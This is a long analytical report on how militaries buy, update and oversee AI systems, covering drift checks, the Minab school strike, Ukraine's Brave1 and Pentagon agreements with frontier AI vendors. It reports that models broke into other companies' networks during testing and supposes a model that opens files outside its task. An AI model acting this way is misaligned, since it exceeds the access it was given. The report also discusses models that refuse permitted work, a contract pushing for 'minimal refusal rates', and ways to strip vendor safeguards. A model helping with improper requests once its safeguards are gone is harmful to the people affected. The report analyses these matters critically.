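A buyer's test results start to go out of date as soon as troops begin using a model. The vendor may retrain or replace the model, and its performance may drift even if nobody changes the software.

Old figures for Maven suggest that conditions can greatly affect its accuracy. According to the Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified roughly 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The current system may be much better.

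### Noticing drift

Software in the field doesn't record the vehicles it misses, so the buyer has to look for them. Suppose the Army's drone software found 90 per cent of vehicles in its acceptance test. Each month, analysts search recent footage by hand until they have found 200 vehicles, then count how many of those the software also found. The Army investigates if the count is below 170. If the software's true rate is still 90 per cent, the Army will investigate unnecessarily in about one month in 100. If the rate has dropped to 80 per cent, the Army has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

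The check takes up analysts' time, and they have to choose footage from all the places where units use the software. Watching for a fall in the model's average confidence score takes less work but is less reliable, because a model can give a high score to a wrong answer about something that was not in its training data.

### One update, from notice to rollback

In this invented example, the enemy repaints its vehicles and the monthly count drops to 158. The vendor retrains the model and offers version 2. Under a well-drafted contract, the update would then go through six steps, and the Army could stop it at any of them.

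The vendor first notifies the Army of the update, for example 30 days before release. The Army can then refuse it if the contract forbids changes without the Army's consent. If the contract has no such clause and the software updates itself over a network, soldiers may learn of the change only when the product starts to behave differently.

The next step is a change record, which lists the new training images and their origin, the changes to code and settings, and the vendor's own test results. The Army can refuse to start testing until the record is complete. The record also helps testers decide what to test. In this case, they see from it that nearly all the new images were taken in summer, so they add more snow scenes.

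For the retest, the Army runs both versions on the same 1,000 images, each showing one vehicle. Version 2 finds 130 vehicles that version 1 missed and misses 30 that version 1 found, so the overall detection rate rises from 79 to 89 per cent. But in the 150 snow images, version 2 finds only three vehicles that version 1 missed and misses 15 that version 1 found, so its detection rate in snow is eight percentage points lower. If the two versions were equally good in snow, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

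The official responsible for the risk then approves the version, rejects it or limits its use. In this case, the official might approve version 2 for units in warm regions and keep the others on version 1 until the vendor fixes the problem.

The Army releases version 2 in stages. A few units receive it first, and the Army halts the release if their results fall below a level it set beforehand. If a serious fault appears later, the Army rolls back to version 1. It can do this only if it still has a working copy and the vendor has agreed to support the old version for a while.

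The Army has much less control when the vendor runs the model as a service:

| Step | Model on the Army's own computers | Model the vendor runs as a service |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Army can refuse installation | Army may learn the date but rarely sets it |
| Change record | Army can refuse to test without one | Vendor decides what to disclose, unless the contract does |
| Retest | Army can fail the new version | Army can test before release only with early access |
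| Approval | Army can withhold it | Army can keep its own users off the new version |
| Staged release | Army chooses the units and can halt | Army can limit access if the platform allows it |
| Rollback | Army reinstalls the old version | Possible only while the vendor still offers it |

Each stop also leaves Army units using a version that misses a fifth of enemy vehicles until the retest is finished. An urgent security patch may not be able to wait 30 days, so the contract should include a faster process for patches, with the full retest afterwards. The Pentagon's demand for new frontier models within 30 days of public release leaves little time for any of this.

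### The Software Acquisition Pathway

The US military has a process for software that keeps changing after delivery. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) tells programme managers to treat development as continuing throughout a system's life, instead of buying a product and then maintaining it.

The pathway starts with planning. The future users draft a statement of the capabilities they need, and the programme manager writes an acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying, delivering and supporting the software. It covers cybersecurity, intellectual property and long-term product support. A separate test strategy names the independent testers and describes how they will judge the software. The manager also needs a cost estimate and a user agreement, which commits users' time to the project and specifies who decides whether a release is ready.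 A senior official, the decision authority, must confirm that the plans and resources are adequate before the programme moves on.

In the execution phase, the programme must put a first usable version into operation within a year of committing money to development, or on the weapon's schedule if the software is embedded in a weapon. New releases follow at least once a year, and users assess each year whether the results are worth the investment. The software should also report on its own performance, security and anomalies while it runs. The buyer can therefore demand changes regularly. Its intellectual property strategy should ensure that it regularly receives source code, test results and datasets.

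Software also needs an authority to operate, an approval in which an official accepts the cybersecurity risk of running it on a military network. This approval traditionally lasts for a fixed period. Under a continuous authority to operate, the software is tested and monitored automatically, and new versions can be released under the existing approval as long as the results remain satisfactory. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) describes a wider move from periodic checkpoints to continuous monitoring.

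Continuous authorisation suits frequent updates, but it relies mainly on evidence about security. A model that stops recognising repainted trucks after an update may have no security flaw, so it could keep its authorisation. Someone other than the authoriser has to be responsible for stopping updates that make the model less accurate.

In a memo of 22 July 2026, the Army made the pathway mandatory for its software development, MeriTalk reported. In the same memo, the Army told managers to prefer commercial products to custom development, though the Pentagon designed the pathway for custom software. A frontier model that the Army rents may never go through the pathway.

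### Two invented programmes

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway gives programme offices guidance on handling AI. It follows two invented programmes through the planning phase. One is a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence, and recommends targets to a human operator. It runs on computers near the front, where connections are poor. The other is a flight planner that uses ordinary software to calculate fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. Both programmes follow the same rules, so a gap that causes trouble only for the targeting system is probably related to AI.

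From earlier research, Lugo and Davis identified eight properties of AI that matter to a buyer:

- Training and test data are part of what the buyer needs to acquire.
- Models change, and their performance drifts.
- Outputs vary with inputs and conditions, so exhaustive testing is impossible.
- Limited explanations make it harder to hold people accountable.
- Ethics, privacy, law and human oversight can decide whether a system is acceptable.
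- Outside models, datasets and tools bring in their suppliers' risks.
- Models and tools go out of date quickly.
- Speed, cost and performance often depend on specialised processors.

They then chose five of ten candidate episodes and compared each with about 20 policy documents. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, responsibility, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was no meaningful guidance.

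| Episode | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No required content on the origin of training data, label quality, dataset versions or data for retraining |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific guidance sits in supplements, outside the core instructions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, training settings, weights and software |
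| Lifecycle management | Partial | No standard thresholds for drift or triggers for retraining and re-authorisation |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to confirm that people can supervise and override the system |

The targeting system received one rating of "explicit", four of "partial" and none of "absent". Lugo and Davis judged the guidance for the flight planner generally sufficient in all five episodes.

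The single "explicit" rating is somewhat generous, since it assumes that the office finds and uses the supplements. That nothing was rated "absent" also depends on how they divided the subject. For example, they rated lifecycle management "partial" because it combines monitoring after award, on which a White House memorandum gives fairly direct advice, with drift detection, for which they found no standard criteria.

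A programme office that knows it needs drift limits and retraining triggers could write its own. Otherwise it may rely on the contractor's. Lugo and Davis also warn that an office may treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skip the performance checks, in which case the fault in snow would reach the troops. They recommend an AI branch of the pathway that would require plans to describe the training and test data and state what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorisation.

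Because the study uses invented programmes, it can show that the rules omit something, which anyone can check by reading them, but not how often real offices fill the gap themselves or whether a written trigger leads to better models. One person, the author with experience of defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so the study doesn't measure how far another expert would agree. It also stops before execution, when updates happen, and Lugo and Davis caution that it may apply less well to office tools such as GenAI.mil.

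Earlier research used documents collected in November 2025, and the rules have changed since then. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, requires military organisations to set measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them continuously in use. It also says that contracts will give the government access to contractors' performance data. These provisions partly address drift in a model's performance, but they do not specify how far its benchmark results may fall before someone must retrain or withdraw it.

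The new traceability rules require organisations to record the models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". Read literally, this wording covers an AI tool that helped write a program's code, but perhaps not the images used to train a targeting model to recognise tanks.

### When a changed system needs a new legal review

An update can also undermine a weapon's legal approval, because it may change facts the lawyers relied on, such as how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Allenhöfer argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that a state must repeat its review when a system's functions or qualities change "beyond a certain threshold", but she does not say where the threshold lies.

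One workable rule would be to repeat the review whenever an update changes something that the last review relied on. Adding pickup trucks to the list of targets would require a new review, as would letting the software attack without waiting for an operator, but fixing a bug that crashes the software normally would not. The retrained drone model is a harder case. If lawyers approved version 1 for use in snow because it performed well there, they need to review version 2, but if they approved it only for deserts, they probably don't. The rule works only if lawyers write down their assumptions in terms that testers can measure.

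Ten updates might each be too small to require a new legal review but together produce a very different weapon. The buyer should therefore compare each new version with the last one the lawyers reviewed, not just with the version before it.

Allenhöfer wants supply contracts to oblige manufacturers to comply with repeat reviews, accept requests for changes and carry them out. The contract would also have to give the lawyers the change record, the test results and access to engineers who can answer their questions. It would have to cover support for the old version too, since troops may need it while the review continues. The parties should agree on how to price changes, because a vendor could otherwise agree to make them and then quote a prohibitive price.

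An army that rents a frontier model has little hope of getting such changes, so it might do better to ask for the right to stay on the version its lawyers reviewed, or to switch off new features. Some systems would not trigger a repeat review in any case. In Britain, as Sari explained, weapons reviews are not mandatory for decision-support software, so a program that recommends targets could be updated many times without ever being reviewed.

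### The Minab strike and who holds the records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and attributed the strike to the United States. Other reported tolls range from 150 to 175. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had also found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

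AI's role is much less certain. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes in Iran, and the system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline overstates them, since the officials named AI as only one of several factors.

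Other reports emphasized people and databases more. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources in March and explained that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* drew on reporting about failures in the military's target databases, including a missed note that the site was a school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that, in his opinion, a human had made the final decision.

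These accounts could all be true. An old database entry could have led Maven to recommend the school, and an officer could have approved the recommendation without a fresh check. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, so officers may have had little time for each one. Alternatively, people may have listed the site years earlier, and Maven may only have displayed it. US forces killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, as Crootof recalls in Lawfare, so a terrible mistake is not in itself evidence that AI was involved.

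An investigator would want to see the database entry and the date it was last checked, the versions of Maven and Claude in use, what the software showed the operator, and what the operator opened before approving the strike. The military probably holds most of these records. It began an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relayed a CNN report. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the military had still not released its findings by 26 November.

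The vendors have said little that outsiders can check. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right, but the evidence that would settle it remains unpublished. Biddle reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike. If he did not know, the company could hardly have used the strike to find or correct a fault in Claude. A military has good reasons to keep classified targeting records from a vendor, but if it does, it has to investigate failures itself and tell the vendor enough to fix them.

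An earlier case raises doubts about whether the military can always do this. In February 2024, US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, a senior US Central Command official said Maven had helped identify the targets. When reporters asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

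A contract can require software to log its version, its recommendations and the operator's response, but the military has to keep the log and attach it to the record of the strike. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks has a section called "System Oversight", which might cover such duties, but the government redacted the whole section before giving the document to The Intercept. According to Airwars, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery has taken the simpler step of putting a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help an investigator only if it stayed with the information through to the decision to strike.

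## Developing AI together with the vendor

A buyer can take part in development by paying for early versions, supplying data, testing prototypes and telling the engineers what to change. If it waits for updates instead, it can only accept or refuse what the vendor has already built. Ukraine takes part in development with hundreds of companies through Brave1, the state programme that connects its military units with technology firms. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to do something similar with four companies that build frontier models.

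### How Ukrainian soldiers influence designs

Ukraine set up Brave1 in April 2023. Goussac and Boulanin explain that the country needed cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming disrupted the links that remote-controlled drones depend on, but drones that use AI can carry out part of an attack without a link.

Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), which graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is one of the fuller accounts of the programme. The students relied heavily on interviews with people inside the Ukrainian system and were very impressed, so their description of how Brave1 works is more useful than their judgment of its success.

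Grants give the military some influence before a product exists. Brave1 and the armed forces drew up a list of 53 priorities in nine areas, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. A project can receive between 500,000 and 8 million hryvnias (about $12,000 to a little under $200,000), depending on how mature the technology is. Soldiers and officials also help choose the winners. The EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech* describes an EU-funded round in which applicants had to pass a compliance review and a defence assessment and then pitch their idea. The selection committee included the defence ministry and the General Staff.

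Brave1 typically pays grants in instalments as developers reach milestones, its chief executive said in Militarnyi's *Eight Companies Secure Brave1 Funding for Ballistic and Air Defense Missile Development*. Brave1 staff also review the technology and can introduce a company to component suppliers or laboratories. The grants are small by American standards. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported 437 grant contracts worth 745 million hryvnias between January 2024 and mid-2025, an average of about 1.7 million hryvnias (roughly $40,000) each.

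Once a company has a prototype, Brave1 can arrange for soldiers to test it at the front. The company can then list the product on an online market, where more than 1,500 military units have authority to buy. Units review what they have bought and can request products that nobody sells yet.

Units get some of their purchasing power from points, which they earn for verified results in combat and spend on equipment. The General Staff meets Brave1's leaders every week to discuss demand and adjust the points. Raising the reward for destroying radars, for example, would give units more reason to buy drones that can find radars, and companies more reason to build them.

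The Columbia students' main example of a design change involves jammers, not AI. During the fighting for Pokrovsk, an elite Russian drone unit worked out that many Ukrainian jammers were designed mainly for the bands around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz. It started flying its drones at around 3 gigahertz, which made most of the jammers useless. A Ukrainian unit posted an open-ended request on the market and within a month had new jammers covering a broader range, according to one of the unit's drone operators.

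That month was the time from a complaint to a different product. Brave1's average of no more than seven days from order to delivery measures how quickly a unit can get something a company already makes. The students also write that manufacturers return improved equipment to the front within days. This is plausible for a change in software settings, but less so for a new circuit board. None of these figures measures how long a company takes to retrain a recognition model.

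### Training on the buyer's data

For AI, Ukraine's most valuable contribution may be its data. In January 2026 it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). The Dataroom runs on Palantir's technology and contains ordinary and thermal images. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН. One aim is to get better at detecting and destroying Shahed attack drones.

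Another platform, Avengers Labs, holds millions of images from cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain became the first foreign country with access when it signed an agreement on 24 August 2026. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies may train models there on some five million frames of combat footage, and that the data stays inside Ukraine's protected system.

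A ministry that keeps its data on its own platform can choose which companies get access and which images they see, and it can expel a company that breaks the rules. It could also hold back some images to test every company's model. Ukraine, which uses this arrangement, does not have to audit what each company does with copies of its images. For a small firm without its own combat footage, access may be worth more than a grant.

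Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the systems label something harmless as a target, which a buyer would also need to know.

Other figures on Brave1 mostly measure activity. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reported nearly 4,900 registered developments and 2.6 billion hryvnias in grants by December 2025. For June 2026, Euromaidan Press reported more than 3,600 developments, $50 million in grants and over $235 million in orders. A drop of a quarter in six months is unlikely, so the two sources probably count developments differently. Neither reports how many designs companies changed in response to soldiers' feedback.

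### What fast feedback leaves out

A soldier's review is good evidence about whether a product works in the conditions that soldier met, but poor evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose 20 units each try a new version of a drone's recognition software once, and none reports a serious error. By the calculation in the section on testing, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the software makes such an error less than about 14 per cent of the time. If the company releases another version a month later, the count of trials restarts from zero unless someone can show that the change could not have affected the result.

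Soldiers also notice some failures more easily than others. They can see that a drone flew past a tank, but they may never find out that the vehicle it destroyed behind enemy lines was a civilian van. A scheme that awards units points for verified hits could make this bias worse, because software that holds back when unsure will probably produce fewer hits.

Brave1's legal and ethical review could catch some of this, but outsiders know little about how it works. Goussac and Boulanin report that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation does not intend to propose any regulation of defence AI, because it wants companies to innovate quickly. They observe that states under acute pressure may knowingly accept weaker governance.

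Ukraine has an active state auditor, the Accounting Chamber. It found that some of the products Brave1 paid for had reached the armed forces and been used in combat, but that management shortcomings limited the system's efficiency, dev.ua reported. The responsible minister's summary of the same audit, relayed by ArmyInform, covered the successes. The auditor has been much more critical of military purchasing in general. More than half of the government contracts it examined for Ukrainian-made unmanned systems broke procurement law, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement*. In August 2026, the Accounting Chamber's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026) put non-compliance across weapons buying and development at almost 350 billion hryvnias. These audits concern contracts and money, and Brave1 accounts for only a small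 part of the spending. They provide little evidence about whether the drones are safe, but a ministry that struggles to manage its contracts may also struggle to record which unit flew which version of a model.

Accepting less assurance may still have been the right choice. The operator at Pokrovsk told the students that his unit "took a lot of casualties" while its jammers did not work. If soldiers are dying for lack of a product, more will die during an extra month of testing, and a jammer that fails is no worse than the useless one it replaced. The argument is much weaker for software that chooses what to attack, since its mistakes can kill people who had no say in the decision.

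### Copying Brave1 in peacetime

A peacetime army could copy the market and the grants fairly easily, but the feedback would be harder to reproduce. Ukrainian companies get daily trials against an enemy that is trying to defeat their products, while a peacetime army has exercises, in which its own soldiers play the enemy.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Ukrainian soldiers order equipment and send feedback on their personal phones, which works because their government classifies relatively little of this information. Columbia SIPA calls the practice "structurally incompatible" with how the United States classifies information. An American company might therefore learn that its drone had failed without learning where, or what the enemy was doing at the time.

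Ukrainian vendors also have unusually strong reasons to listen to the military, because sixty per cent of the country's defence manufacturing capacity stood idle in 2025 for lack of contracts. A drone company short of work may redesign its product for a single brigade. Frontier AI vendors sell mainly to civilians and have much less reason to do this.

Brave1 may also get credit for work that soldiers did themselves. Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026) cautions that frontline units do a significant share of the prototyping and improvement, and that much of this work never becomes public. A country that copied the online market might not get the same results if its soldiers couldn't modify drones themselves.

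Six companies won awards in the first phase of *BraveTech EU*, a joint programme between the European Defence Agency and Ukraine. The second phase is meant to return test results to developers so that they can refine their designs. The Columbia students found that several American efforts, including an Army drone marketplace, have little coordination between them and that their funding does not reach front-line units. They recommend a single market for all approved commercial equipment.

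### The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI agents for a range of military tasks. The office said it wanted both the companies' technology and their "talent", and that working together would help the companies understand national security problems (CDAO, 2025).

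The $200 million for each agreement is the most the Pentagon can pay, not an amount it has committed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when OpenAI's agreement began in June 2025. HigherGov's procurement record, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, shows that by the end of March 2026 the award's recorded value had risen by one dollar and its end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027. A public record may leave out payments for classified work. Still, if the Pentagon had much influence over OpenAI in those months, that influence probably did not come from money already committed.

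In September 2026, Biddle described more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept had sued to obtain. The government had blacked out large parts of them.

All four agreements include an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for benchmarks, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how other customers use them and where the technology is heading. They also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies. Google agreed to give briefings on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

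The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon gives a company 1,000 questions about intelligence reports, with answers from experienced analysts. The company's model gets 60 per cent right. Its engineers find that the model confuses the names of military units, so they tune it on more examples, and it then gets 75 per cent on the same questions. The Pentagon tests both versions on 1,000 similar questions that it had withheld from the company. The original model gets 60 per cent and the tuned one 66 per cent. The tuning has helped, but more than half of the apparent gain came from fitting the model to the questions the company had seen.

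"Refinement" could also mean that a company improves only the instructions and tools around its model and leaves the model itself unchanged, which might be all that a staff officer needs. Biddle gives no example of a model that changed because of a benchmark or a briefing, so the agreements show only what the two sides intended to do. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions.

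Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined situation. Officers might plan an evacuation with a model's help, then learn from the organiser that the network has failed and the model's last answer relied on an old map. These exercises can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. They can also teach engineers how a headquarters works in practice, including who checks the model's answers when staff are tired.

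Under its agreement of 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system, including at the combatant commands that run operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes these engineers as having security clearances.

These engineers may give American vendors the closest equivalent of the feedback that Ukrainian companies get from the front. An engineer who sits beside the users can see within minutes that a model has misread a report, and may know how to fix it. But much of what the engineer sees will be classified, so it could be hard to give uncleared colleagues enough detail to correct the underlying model. The engineer also works for the vendor, so a commander who asks whether the system is reliable enough for tomorrow's operation will get an expert opinion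 that isn't independent.

Vendors also influence the Pentagon. Google's agreement calls for the company to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, so a vendor helps write the plans that will determine how much the Pentagon buys from vendors. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' staff had been far more closely involved in the military's AI development than people had understood.

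### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

An updated version of OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003, suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. It lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. According to Biddle, it defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The consumer version of ChatGPT, by contrast, refused to help rank targets for drone strikes.

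A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text under it.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. When it asked whether the version with the refusal clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

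OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language. It said the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower, since it would be true even if an earlier version of the contract had contained the phrase. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the contract that would settle the question.

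The signed paper of 6 February counts against OpenAI's account, but does not disprove it. There may have been two texts called P00003, a draft with the clause and a final version without it, and the signatures may belong to the second. A government office could easily have released the wrong file.

The Pentagon asked for the clause whichever version was final, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. If OpenAI's account is right, the company rejected the clause and the Pentagon gave way. If the released version was final, OpenAI accepted a duty, at least on paper, to deliver models that rarely refuse requests. The documents do not show which refusals the Pentagon wanted to prevent.

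### A more convenient model or a safer one

The Pentagon could have had a good reason for wanting fewer refusals. A model that will not discuss air strikes is of little use to officers who plan them, and they may turn to a worse tool. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Biddle that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards.

A single refusal rate cannot distinguish between these aims. In a hypothetical example, officers send a model 1,000 requests. The military's own lawyers consider 950 proper and 50 improper, such as a request to search an American citizen's private messages without authority.

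| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper requests refused (of 950) | 95 | 19 | 5 |
| Improper requests refused (of 50) | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Overall refusal rate | 14 per cent | 6.4 per cent | 1 per cent |

A buyer that asks for the lowest refusal rate will get Model C, which helps with nine out of ten improper requests. Model B is almost as convenient for officers doing their jobs, and it refuses most improper requests. To get Model B, the buyer would have to specify two refusal rates, such as at most 2 per cent of proper requests and at least 90 per cent of improper ones. It would also have to list the requests it considers improper, and an outsider could then ask to see the list.

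Joint development therefore gives the buyer a way to change a model without giving it a particular reason to make the model safer. A refusal inconveniences the Pentagon's users immediately, but they may never notice when the model answers an improper request, and the harm will usually fall on someone else. The Pentagon could use the same refinement clause to ask for fewer invented facts, better records or clearer warnings when the model is unsure. It may have done so in a passage that the government redacted, but the released text describes only one specific change to a model's behaviour, which is fewer refusals.

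OpenAI is probably not the only company involved. Reason magazine cites a report in The Verge that the government versions of Claude have "looser guardrails". Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its ordinary models should behave, but it has not published the modified constitutions for these versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed only the refusals that got in the way of legitimate work.

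When the military and a vendor work closely together, it can also be harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. If the Pentagon chose the benchmark, OpenAI tuned the model to it and an OpenAI engineer set up the system at a headquarters, the Pentagon and OpenAI could plausibly blame each other when the system fails. The agreement would need to assign responsibility for each step in advance. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February agreement might do this. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

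### Vendors' forecasts of their own risks

The four companies also agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers their own future models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies are good at such forecasts and know what is coming next. The Pentagon wants to avoid being surprised by a new model or feature.

There is a reasonable case for consulting vendors. A vendor learns from its civilian users, and it knows what it is training months before a customer can test it. If a company expects its next model to be much better at breaking into computer networks and tells the military early, the military can tighten access before the model arrives.

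Khlaaf objects that a company reporting on its own product has a conflict of interest. In her view, the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Such warnings can even work as advertising, because they imply that the product is extremely powerful and that the customer should buy it before a rival does. A warning that the model misreads handwritten coordinates would not help sell it. Khlaaf prefers independent assessments and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let companies settle questions of risk when lives depend on the answer.

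She also doubts that the companies are competent to build safeguards, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents are a reason to doubt the companies' control over their models, but they also show why the Pentagon needs to hear from vendors, since it was the companies that disclosed them.

Khlaaf's criticism is strongest against a buyer that treats the forecasts as an assessment. The Pentagon could instead use them as a list of things to test, and ask for predictions specific enough to check. For example, a company might estimate that its next model will open files outside its assigned task in 2 per cent of trials. The Pentagon could run the trials when the model arrived. If the rate was 10 per cent, the Pentagon would know that the model opens such files more often than predicted, and it would have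 reason to trust the company's next forecast less.

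## Disputes over permitted use and vendor safeguards

The Pentagon was asking OpenAI for a model that seldom refuses and, at the same time, pressing vendors to give up their say over how the military uses their products. A vendor can limit military use through a contract that lists forbidden uses, or through vendor safeguards, which are technical limits that the vendor builds in or operates. The Pentagon's campaign against such limits led to a public break with Anthropic in February 2026 and to ongoing lawsuits.

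### Contract terms and technical safeguards

A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and the vendor can enforce it only if it learns of a breach. On a classified network, it may never learn of one. If it does, it can complain, sue or withdraw the model, usually after the forbidden use has happened. A safeguard can prevent the use, but whoever runs the safeguard can usually switch it off.

| Limit | How the vendor enforces it | How the buyer can remove it |
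|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Objects, sues or ends the agreement | Negotiates new terms or signs with another vendor |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline certain requests, wherever it runs | Asks for a different version, or retrains the model if it has the weights |
| Filters | Runs software beside the model that blocks requests or answers | Switches them off if it controls the platform; otherwise needs the vendor's consent |
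| Usage monitoring | Reviews logs, then warns or suspends users | Keeps the logs on its own network |
| Control of access | Suspends the service | Runs the model on its own computers |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits, gives the fullest public account of vendor limits in military use. Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

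Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning attacks in which no person decides to strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

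Vendors can also adjust technical limits when a customer asks. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

In a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it. The General Services Administration briefly proposed a similar term for civilian agencies.

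The memo also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this wording can cover technical limits as well as contract terms. A vendor could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses to discuss air strikes, which the Pentagon would prefer not to depend on.

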